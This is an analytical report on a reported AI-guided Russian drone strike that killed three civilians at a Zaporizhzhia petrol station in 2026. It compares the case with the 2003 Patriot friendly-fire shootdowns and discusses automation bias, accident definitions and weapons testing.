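He also said that the V2U's drives had grown from 128 gigabytes to between 2 and 4 terabytes, and took this to mean that its neural networks were getting larger. A detector like YOLOv5 takes up well under a gigabyte, so most of the extra space more likely holds terrain images or recorded video. More images would let the drone navigate over a larger area or in different seasons, but would not help it tell a delivery van from an army van.

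Beskrestnov says Russian systems can now recognise a soldier by the weapon in his hands. In RT's *Командир Балу* (2026), a Russian soldier with the call sign Balu went further, saying that AI drones near Lyman were picking out Ukrainian uniforms. He commands a vehicle section in a drone battalion, so he may know about the software only secondhand. Such details are difficult to make out with a small camera. From 100 metres up, a 60-degree lens takes in a strip of ground about 115 metres wide, so each pixel in a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 6 centimetres. At that scale, a rifle and a spade are both about 15 pixels long and one or two wide.

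Russia is also putting the type of computer used in the V2U into other weapons. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (November 2026) reported Jetson Orin modules in several kinds of strike weapon with machine vision. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (November 2026), a study by the Ukrainian research group Molfar and the news site AIN, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select their own targets. Such a missile can carry a far larger warhead than the V2U's 3 kg, so misidentifying a target would kill more people.

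## The strike on a Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026

Ukrainian investigators also reported a Jetson Orin in the Molniya drone that exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, on the afternoon of 6 July 2026. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The investigators concluded that Russian operators had chosen the petrol station but let software pick what the drone would hit there.

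The Molniya is a small fixed-wing drone built from plywood and other simple parts. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) lists it among Russia's cheapest weapons, with a stated range of up to 40 km. Pilots normally fly it by radio. According to Ukrainian officials, Russia began testing AI-guided versions over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026, about two months before the strike.

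### From launch to the wall

The fullest account is Kramer's investigation, published seven weeks after the attack. The operators programmed the drone to fly to a specific petrol station, and it kept to its course by visual navigation. Near the station, the software was to look for a type of object its developers had trained it to recognise, most likely propane tanks, and steer the drone into it.

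The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

The first local reports did not mention AI. At 17:23 that day, KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported one woman dead and ten people injured, citing the rescue service. Four hours later, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, citing Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration (not Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister). Both counts add up to eleven people, so the third victim probably died later of their injuries.

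Fedorov said that the drone had struck the grounds of the station and damaged cars there, and the report does not mention a wall. A wall at the edge of the forecourt would fit both versions. The rescue service referred to strikes by more than one drone, and air defence officials later said that the drone had flown in a group of about six. Published accounts do not explain what happened to the others. If a second drone exploded at the station, it may have caused some of the casualties. The crash into the wall was an exception if the others all reached their targets, but if they all hit buildings, the guidance hardly worked in a city.

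### The evidence that no pilot was flying

The investigators found a camera on the drones but no antenna for receiving an operator's commands. Air defence officials said that none of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting. A pilot using radio would need at least a video signal from the drone, so these findings, if accurate, all but rule out radio control by a pilot. Control through a fibre-optic cable would also explain the lack of transmissions, but investigators would be unlikely to overlook a spool of fibre in the wreckage.

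As with the V2U, the lack of a link does not show that the drone picked its own target. According to Meduza, another reason Ukrainian specialists thought the drones were autonomous was that Russia launched them in large waves. This is weak evidence, because piloted drones attack in waves too.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Jetson Orin "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But visual navigation also needs a computer, so a drone that can only strike a preset point could carry the same module.

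The data on the module is stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said that it was not encrypted, so their specialists could open the terrain images and examine code that showed which types of target, including propane tanks, the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack. A drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates would not need to recognise types of target.

The list shows what the software could look for, but not what it did on 6 July. Kramer writes that the drone "most likely" chose propane tanks, which seems to be an inference from the list. A record of the flight would have shown which object the software picked, or that it had not yet picked one.

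Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Simulated scenes spare developers from collecting thousands of aerial photographs of real petrol stations, but recognition software often does worse on real pictures than on the simulated ones it learned from, because light, dirt and clutter look different.

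It is a little surprising that the specialists could read the module. Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who reported on the V2U, noted that an AI Molniya shot down by Ukrainian crews had a separate circuit to blow it up when someone opened the top cover. Developers who add such a circuit would normally encrypt the data as well, but an oversight is plausible in an experimental weapon.

### Who examined the wreckage

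All these findings come from Ukrainian officials or specialists who worked with them. The officials showed reporters the debris of two drones that had not exploded, and The New York Times photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia's confirmation therefore covers only the hardware of two other drones.

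Ukraine has an interest in this story because it wants tighter controls on the chips that reach Russia, and an attack by a "Terminator", as the city's air defence commander put it, attracts more attention than another drone strike. But Ukraine was testing self-targeting drones in Crimea at the time, so publicity about the dangers of such weapons could hurt its own programme. The officials' account is consistent with wreckage Ukraine found before 6 July, which also had a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna.

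There is good evidence that Russia was sending drones to Zaporizhzhia that could pick their own aim point, but weaker evidence that this drone did so before it crashed. No outside expert has published an examination of its software. The case is still much better documented than the V2U attack on the market at Velykyi Burluk, because it has three named victims, a known time and place, and recovered hardware.

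Later coverage draws on Kramer's investigation, so it does not independently confirm it. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, added that Ukraine's military intelligence had reported on 12 August that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contained a Jetson Orin. Markings on the Jetson gave a production date of March 2025, well after Western governments had restricted exports to Russia.

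Nvidia calls the module a consumer-grade product for "students, developers, and startups" and says it does not sell the module in Russia, though it acknowledges that resellers offer it widely. In a statement to Gizmodo for *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, the company said that it cannot track products after sale but will act if it finds a customer breaking American export controls. A pocket-sized module that costs a few hundred dollars is hard to keep out of any country. Controls may raise the price or slow deliveries, but manufacturers can tolerate both because each drone needs only one module.

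### Whether it was the first

Bondar judged that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killed civilians. That description excludes the Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in 2024, which killed soldiers if the account of it is true. Bondar had already written of civilian casualties from the V2U, so she evidently requires more evidence to call a case documented than to report it. Earlier deaths may well have gone unrecorded, since an autonomous drone that explodes as intended destroys much of the evidence.

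News outlets soon dropped some of these qualifications. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, a claim that covers soldiers as well as civilians.

It is also debatable whether the drone was an autonomous weapon under the American definition. An operator who sends a drone against the propane tanks at a particular petrol station has arguably selected a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. On this reading, the software only chose an aim point. This is useful because visual navigation may bring a drone to the right block but leave it some distance from the right object.

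The drone was an autonomous weapon if its software could attack matching objects away from the programmed site, which would then have been only a starting point. If it had strayed off course, it could have attacked another petrol station, or a school with a gas tank in its yard. If the code confined the search to the programmed site, the drone would have ignored both. Ukrainian specialists who have read the code could probably say which is true, but the published accounts leave this out.

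On the standard view of autonomy the case is easier, because it is enough that no person picked the tank.

### People chose the station, and nobody chose the wall

Whether this was an unintended engagement depends on which part of the attack is in question.

Russia chose the site deliberately. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. They do not know why Russia chose these targets for its tests. One possible reason is that a drone without a link sends nothing back, so its developers need targets where they can confirm a hit in some other way. A petrol station does not move, looks much the same everywhere and burns visibly, and Ukrainian officials announce a hit within hours.

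A petrol station is a civilian object under the law of war unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. Soldiers do fill up at ordinary stations, so Russia could try to argue that this one made such a contribution. The commander would still have had to weigh the expected harm to the people at the pumps. Either way, the commander meant to attack the station and software had no part in that decision, so the strike was not an unintended engagement. If it was unlawful, the people who ordered it are responsible.

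The software's task was to find an object at the station. If it picked out the propane tanks, it did what its developers had trained it to do. But a camera cannot recognise a tank hidden behind an apartment building, so a drone that flew into the building may still have been navigating by its stored pictures of the ground and not yet have picked out a target. In that case target selection had nothing to do with the deaths, and an older drone navigating the same way could have hit the same building.

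Alternatively, the drone may have detected the tanks past the corner of the building or above its roof, turned towards them, and lost height or drifted sideways on the way in. Homing software does not check whether the wings will clear obstacles beside the path. In that case, the software's choice of target would have caused the deaths, because the turn towards the tanks would have put the drone into the wall. Only a flight record could show which of these happened.

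Neither the operators nor the software chose to hit the wall, so the crash fits the American definition of an unintended engagement. But the planned attack also endangered the three people who died. If the drone had hit the propane tanks, the explosion might have killed the same people or more. A commander willing to blow up a busy petrol station could regard those deaths as part of the plan, not as unintended collateral damage.

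An army could therefore record three deaths beside the wall as an accident, but not three deaths beside the pumps. So an army that attacks civilian sites can have a low accident rate and still kill many civilians.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a much wider test in its incident monitor. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) lists the strike as an "AI incident" because the use of an AI system led directly to deaths, regardless of intent. This is a reasonable way to collect cases, but the entry's AI-generated summary describes the drone as independently selecting and striking a petrol station. People selected the station, and the drone missed its target. The first error is more serious because it attributes the operators' decision to the machine.

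"AI accident" is more useful as a narrower term for harm that results from a fault in the AI and that its users did not want. The deliberate choice of the station would then not count, and neither would a correct choice of the tanks. The crash would count if the fault lay in the visual navigation or the homing software, but not if a gust or a broken control surface threw the drone off course.

A pilot with a clear picture would probably have steered around the building. The pilot might also have seen people running and turned away, but a pilot ordered to hit a petrol station in the afternoon would have had little reason to do so. Piloted drones crash into walls too, because radio links tend to fail behind buildings. It is uncertain whether removing the pilot made this attack more dangerous for people under the flight path.

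The effect of haste is easier to see. Trials on an empty range could reveal a fault as basic as hitting a tall obstacle, but Russia was testing an experimental drone over an inhabited city. Its engineers have a reason to fix the fault, since each drone that hits a wall is wasted, but no such reason to make the drone abort when people are close to the target, because an aborted strike would look like a failure to them.

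### Other strikes on petrol stations

The attack was one of many on Ukrainian petrol stations in the summer of 2026, so the choice of target does not by itself suggest that the drone was autonomous. UNN's *Russians attacked a gas station and a parking lot in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) described a strike on 23 June. UNN reported another in the city on 9 July, three days after the deaths of Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy. On 3 August drones attacked a station in Zaporizhzhia and then one in the neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk region, where an emergency worker and his young son were among the dead, according to ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026).

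| Date in 2026 | Place | Killed | Injured | Reported evidence of AI targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Zaporizhzhia | 0 | 1 | No |
| 6 July | Zaporizhzhia | 3 | About 8 | Yes |
| 9 July | Zaporizhzhia | 1 | 3 | No |
| 3 August | Zaporizhzhia | 0 | 3 | No |
| 3 August | Dnipropetrovsk region | 3 | 6 | No |

The "No" entries mean that the reports do not mention AI. This is weak evidence that the drones had none, because the first reports on 6 July did not mention it either. Some of the other drones may have had the same software, but finding out would require a recovered computer.

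UKRNAFTA (2026), a Ukrainian oil company, counted more than 30 of its stations destroyed in the first seven months of 2026, or about one a week. This campaign needed no new technology, because piloted drones and drones with preset coordinates can both burn down a petrol station.

In another attack that week, on the evening of 3 July, Russian drones hit a Zaporizhzhia branch of the parcel company Nova Poshta and killed an employee, RBC-Ukraine reported. Beskrestnov later said the Russians had taught a neural network to recognise Nova Poshta. There is no public evidence that the drones on 3 July carried such a network, but Russia was testing AI-guided Molniyas in the city during that period. If investigators recovered a computer from the attack, its target list would be worth comparing with the one from the petrol station.

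The three deaths are also a very small part of the harm to civilians in this war. The UN human rights office verified about 15,280 civilians killed or injured in Ukraine in the first eight months of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier (Global Issues, *Ukraine war ‘a human rights catastrophe’ that must end, says Türk*, 2026). Weapons that people aimed, or sent to coordinates they had entered, almost certainly caused the great majority of these casualties.

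### Why jamming no longer works

Ukraine could stop an ordinary Molniya by jamming the link to its pilot, but the AI version has no link to jam. False satellite signals probably don't help much either, because the drone navigates visually.

Ukraine's radio detectors also cannot warn of this drone, because they pick up drones by their transmissions and this one transmits nothing. Beskrestnov says it also shows up poorly on radar and gives off little heat, so defenders may not notice it until it is almost overhead.

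Ukrainian defenders now have to hit the AI Molniya physically. Ivan Fedorov announced the first confirmed interception of one, by police, National Guard troops and interceptor crews over Zaporizhzhia. They used the AIR and the Bullet, two interceptor drones from the Ukrainian firm General Cherry. The same two models accounted for 43 per cent of the Molniyas Ukraine brought down in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press, so crews already had practice against the piloted version.

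Interception is harder to scale up than jamming. One jammer can affect every drone within its range that uses the right band, and can be used again the next day, while an interceptor goes after one drone at a time. If defenders first notice six Molniyas 5 km away, flying at 90 km/h, they have 200 seconds to launch at least six interceptors and guide each to its target. If each interception succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the chance of stopping all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so at least one drone would get through in roughly three raids out of four.

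Russian launches are still few enough for this to be manageable. Euromaidan Press reports up to ten Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction, evidently counting all versions. According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments, Russia's 50th Varyag brigade is the main operator of the AI version, alongside Rubicon, a unit that also tests new drones. In June, the Russian state arms group Rostec offered the Molniya for export as the Lightning 13 at a show in Belarus, so other armies may eventually face it too.

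Jamming can also protect people whom a drone's pilot has misidentified, by bringing the drone down. If an autonomous drone makes the same mistake, jamming cannot stop it, so the only defences are interceptors and guns. A drone that an interceptor hits over a city may still fall with its warhead intact.

Jamming alone did not force Russia to take the pilot out of the attack, since Russia was also testing the fibre-optic Molniya, which a pilot can steer despite jamming. A pilot using the cable would have seen the wall. But cable tends to snag among buildings, so Russia may have considered the fibre-optic version poorly suited to a test over a city.

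### The reaction

On 15 June, three weeks before the strike, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that the UN had warned for years against lethal autonomous weapons. "This reality is now upon us," he said (UN Geneva, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk Global Update*). He asked governments to change their laws to require human control.

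On 24 August, the day Semafor reported Kramer's findings, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for international rules on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *World must rein in autonomous weapons* quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which such weapons could target humans. The two had first asked in 2023 for rules by 2026, so the appeal would probably have come even without the strike.

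The Zaporizhzhia drone only partly fits that warning. It killed people, but its target list, as far as officials have described it, consisted of objects. The Red Cross's proposal would restrict a drone that targets propane tanks rather than ban it, and the question would be whether anyone may use it among civilians.

Türk referred to the strike in his opening statement to the council on 7 September, published as *HRC63* (2026). He said he was "horrified by reports" that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians "last month". The attack was in July, and the reports came out in August. He added that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons too, and joined calls for an urgent ban on "weapons that can take lives without human involvement".

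That wording, taken literally, might not cover this attack, because people programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. A government that wanted to keep such a drone could argue that this was enough human involvement. To rule out the Zaporizhzhia attack, a ban would have to specify that a person must choose the particular object or be able to stop the attack. Even then, the only change would have been that a person, rather than the software, chose to hit a propane tank. The law that protects civilian sites already applied to the choice of the station, and it did not prevent the attack.

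Russia had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo wrote about it in August. Its state media have been more open about the technology, and RT ran Beskrestnov's September remarks under a headline that Russia had long used it. Admitting that a drone had picked its own target would do little to excuse an attack on a petrol station, because Russia would still have to explain why its operators chose the site.

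According to Haberler's *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi* (2026), Türk again called for binding rules on autonomous weapons on 13 November, a week before governments met in Geneva to review the weapons convention under which they are discussing a treaty. He said that machines should not make decisions over human life.

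## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Russia was still testing its AI-guided Molniya when it sent the drone over Zaporizhzhia. The US Army's Patriot air defence system, by contrast, had been in service for 19 years when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Within two weeks, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people on board.

Patriot's software classified objects by comparing radar measurements with rules that engineers had written, not by machine learning, so a specialist could trace why it had labeled an object as it did. Its crews were still in a similar position to a drone pilot approving a blurry square on a screen, because they had little time and little other information to check the label.

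### What Patriot automates

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station for its crew. When the radar detects an object, the software follows its path, called a track, and classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In 2003 the Air Force controlled when the batteries could fire, except in self-defence.

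Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence, describes Patriot's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator has few chances to influence the process before launch. Under today's American directive, Patriot in automatic mode would count as an autonomous weapon.

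The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 found its rules too rigid for ambiguous cases, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step.

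In 2003 Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. In both shootdowns, the software classified an aircraft, or a false track near one, as one of these two types of missile.

### The Tornado

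At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. British documents use 22 March, the date in London at the time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the shootdown.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its software classified an object coming directly towards the battery as an anti-radiation missile and showed the symbol for one on the screen. The battery sent an identification signal and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and fired. The object was an aircraft, and the missile killed its pilot, Kevin Main, and its navigator, David Williams, both named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003).

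The software had applied its criteria correctly. Engineers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles that exist worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

An aircraft can normally avoid this kind of mistake by answering an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The Tornado's IFF equipment probably lost power, and the cockpit may not have shown the fault. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any signal during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the Patriot battery. The inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor, though they would have made no difference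 if the power failure stopped the Tornado from answering in either mode.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which would have made a returning Tornado easier to recognise. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew worked on its own, not that software chose its own targets.

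Planners had set the aircraft's route without considering where the Patriot batteries were. A procedure existed for aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the failure.

The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if an operator waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches, the missile may destroy the radar and kill the people beside it.

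British and American investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, said the aircraft's transponder had failed, which led to the misidentification, and found that the Patriot crew had fired in line with its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or the way the Army used it. The British list is more useful for preventing accidents, because a safe system has to allow for identification equipment that sometimes fails.

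Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode that required a human operator to approve each shot, and that the operator accepted the wrong identification.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024).

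### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that this let the system stay in automatic mode without firing, so that people could take a second look at each target.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another US Navy pilot were flying F/A-18s back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also detected the aircraft and concluded that a missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. The agreement made everyone more confident, so the centre ordered the launch of two missiles,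 and White was killed.

Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 while searching for a ballistic missile.

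According to Central Command, people decided to shoot at a target they had misidentified, whereas Hawley says nobody gave an explicit order to shoot. The two accounts may be compatible, since Hawley says the order that was given was in effect an order to engage, and the official summary may record its result instead of its wording. Hawley had studied the inquiry documents, and his account, unlike the summary, explains how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. He is also a long-standing critic of automatic mode, so his reading is not neutral.

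Ding adds that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the same interference could have caused both reports.

The standby order failed because it depended on people remembering which mode the batteries were in. It added a human step before launch, but the director evidently thought another decision would follow that step. There was little time to correct the misunderstanding. Hawley notes that crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time even to ask the Air Force for permission to fire.

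### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. It described this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy, though the exact figure is nearer 4,600 to 1. Six more Iraqi missiles were heading for places Patriot did not need to protect, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Including those lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1.

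As in the example of the V2U and civilian vehicles, false targets multiply when real ones are rare. If F is the number of friendly flights, e the chance that the software mistakes one for a missile, T the number of real missiles and d the chance that it recognises one, then

share of alarms that are false = (F × e) ÷ (F × e + T × d).

Assume that the software recognises every real missile, so d = 1. With 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, the results are:

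| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |

The last row matches what happened. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 friendly flights, so by this measure it handled 99.995 per cent of them correctly. But two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against its own side. (Ding gives 25 per cent, but that includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.) The software may have mislabelled friendly aircraft more often than once in 20,500 flights, since this rate counts only the errors that led to a launch.

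The same error rate would hardly have been noticeable in the kind of war the automatic mode was meant for. If an enemy had fired 1,000 missiles while 1,000 friendly aircraft were flying, the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down would have been 0.05. As an air force wins, friendly aircraft also make up a larger share of the objects in the sky. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that allied air superiority left Patriot crews facing many allied planes instead of many incoming missiles.

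A flight could also pass several batteries, and each could misidentify it. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every unit had seen every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three false targets.

The Tornado's case was worse than the table shows. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, and no real anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none, then T is zero, and every anti-radiation missile alarm was false, however accurate the software was. Better radar would have reduced the number of these alarms, but crews needed to know about Iraq's weapons to judge how little to trust them. The inquiry's advice to narrow the criteria was therefore sound.

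An operator can reduce false alarms only by knowing something the software does not. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have learned from a wider air picture that friendly aircraft were returning by that route, but it lacked the communications equipment to receive that picture, so its approval amounted to agreeing with the software's conclusion.

### Trusting the machine

The crews had also learned not to question the system. The British inquiry found that the Army trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes nearly the same slogan, with "without question" added at the end. Psychologists call this automation bias, in which people rely on a machine more than its record justifies and stop checking its output.

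Hawley investigated the shootdowns after Major General Michael Vane, then in charge of the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He concluded that selection, training and culture had left crews badly prepared for that minute. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had made the Army complacent, and it then cut training and used less experienced crews. Training consisted largely of drills that operators could master without learning when the software was likely to be wrong.

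The British summary calls the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", while the US Army's own board of inquiry criticised the limited standard of training. Both can be right, because the crew had finished a course that taught generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm.

Hawley does not mainly blame the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. The Tornado case supports this, since requiring human approval did not change the outcome. But it does not show that a better crew would have refused to fire. Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the software. He is probably right about a crew as isolated as this one, though the inquiry thought a fuller air picture would have helped.

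Teaching people to distrust the machine is not enough either. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported it was descending. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that training and doctrine can either build in automation bias or reduce it, but that stressed crews may still make mistakes. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025).

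Crews can also trust a system too little. In a mass missile attack, operators who insisted on checking every target would fall behind, and Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. Patriot crews needed to adjust their trust to the situation, but the Army had taught them to trust the system equally in every war.

### What slow development did and did not prevent

The Army's long development of Patriot produced a weapon that worked mechanically. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

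The Army had plenty of warning. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, and Scharre says one known problem was that it could mistake them for anti-radiation missiles. Training exercises had shown that the identification system performed poorly. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of automated air defence, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq. Yet the Army neither fully fixed the software nor taught crews about its weaknesses. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the identification problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

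Ding blames the way the Army bought software. Under the waterfall model, officials settle the requirements first, contractors design and build the system, and operators try it near the end, when changes are expensive. He traces Patriot's problems to at least 1985, when its manufacturer, Raytheon, won a contract to modernise the software. Hawley told him that one early control interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway.

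An earlier accident fits the same pattern. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud because a timing error in its computer grew the longer the computer ran. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

Scharre sees the 2003 shootdowns as "normal accidents", sociologist Charles Perrow's term for inevitable failures in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to step in. This idea explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. A ghost track can require two radars near each other, so testing one battery at a time would have been unlikely to reveal it. But overly broad criteria and unreliable identification signals are ordinary faults that engineers can correct,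 so Ding is right to object to calling them inevitable.

Ding proposes letting operators try the software early and often. His main evidence that this works is planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which struggled with the number of flights until the US Air Force fixed it within 12 hours. That is one operation, and scheduling aircraft is much easier than identifying them within a minute. Still, the Patriot record makes it hard to argue that time alone makes a weapon safe. The Army had 12 years between Hawley's warning and his investigation, but spent few of them correcting the faults he had described. One Ukrainian guidance developer, by contrast, issues an update every few weeks.

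Tests also have to resemble the war the weapon will be used in. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's procedures, displays and software were a poor match for Iraq. A test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft could have shown that Patriot hits missiles, but it would have given little evidence of how often Patriot would fire on friendly aircraft when they outnumbered enemy targets by thousands to one.

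### What changed after the war

After White's death, the Air Force's first response was to bar Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also launched no more missiles. Hawley thought the order had effectively taken Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot protected.

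Britain concentrated on identification. It accepted recommendations to test each aircraft's identification equipment by signal after take-off, as well as on the ground, and to change the Tornado's warning system so that the cockpit would show every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the encrypted identification signal, creating safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over each engagement. It also wanted better links between air defence systems, having found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

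The Army later added checks to the firing process and wrote new software to correct some of the faults seen in Iraq. Training now includes situations like those of 2003 and teaches crews how to question a classification. By 2017, however, Hawley reported that courses were not substantially longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. The same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of upgraded software, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised.

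## How armies test and approve autonomous weapons

The US Army sent Patriot to war in 2003 with faults it had already seen in tests. Ukrainian officials have far less time to find such faults before soldiers use a weapon. For example, Ukraine's one-click interceptor for Shahed drones went from prototype to combat in less than a year.

### From the workshop to the unit in Ukraine

A Ukrainian developer with a working prototype often goes first to Brave1, which the government set up in April 2023. Brave1 gives grants, has military specialists assess the design and connects the developer with units willing to try it. The Shahed interceptor was tested in combat this way. Unlike Patriot's tests, these trials take place in the war the weapon is meant for, but they mostly show whether it hits enemy targets and tell less about whether it avoids friendly ones.

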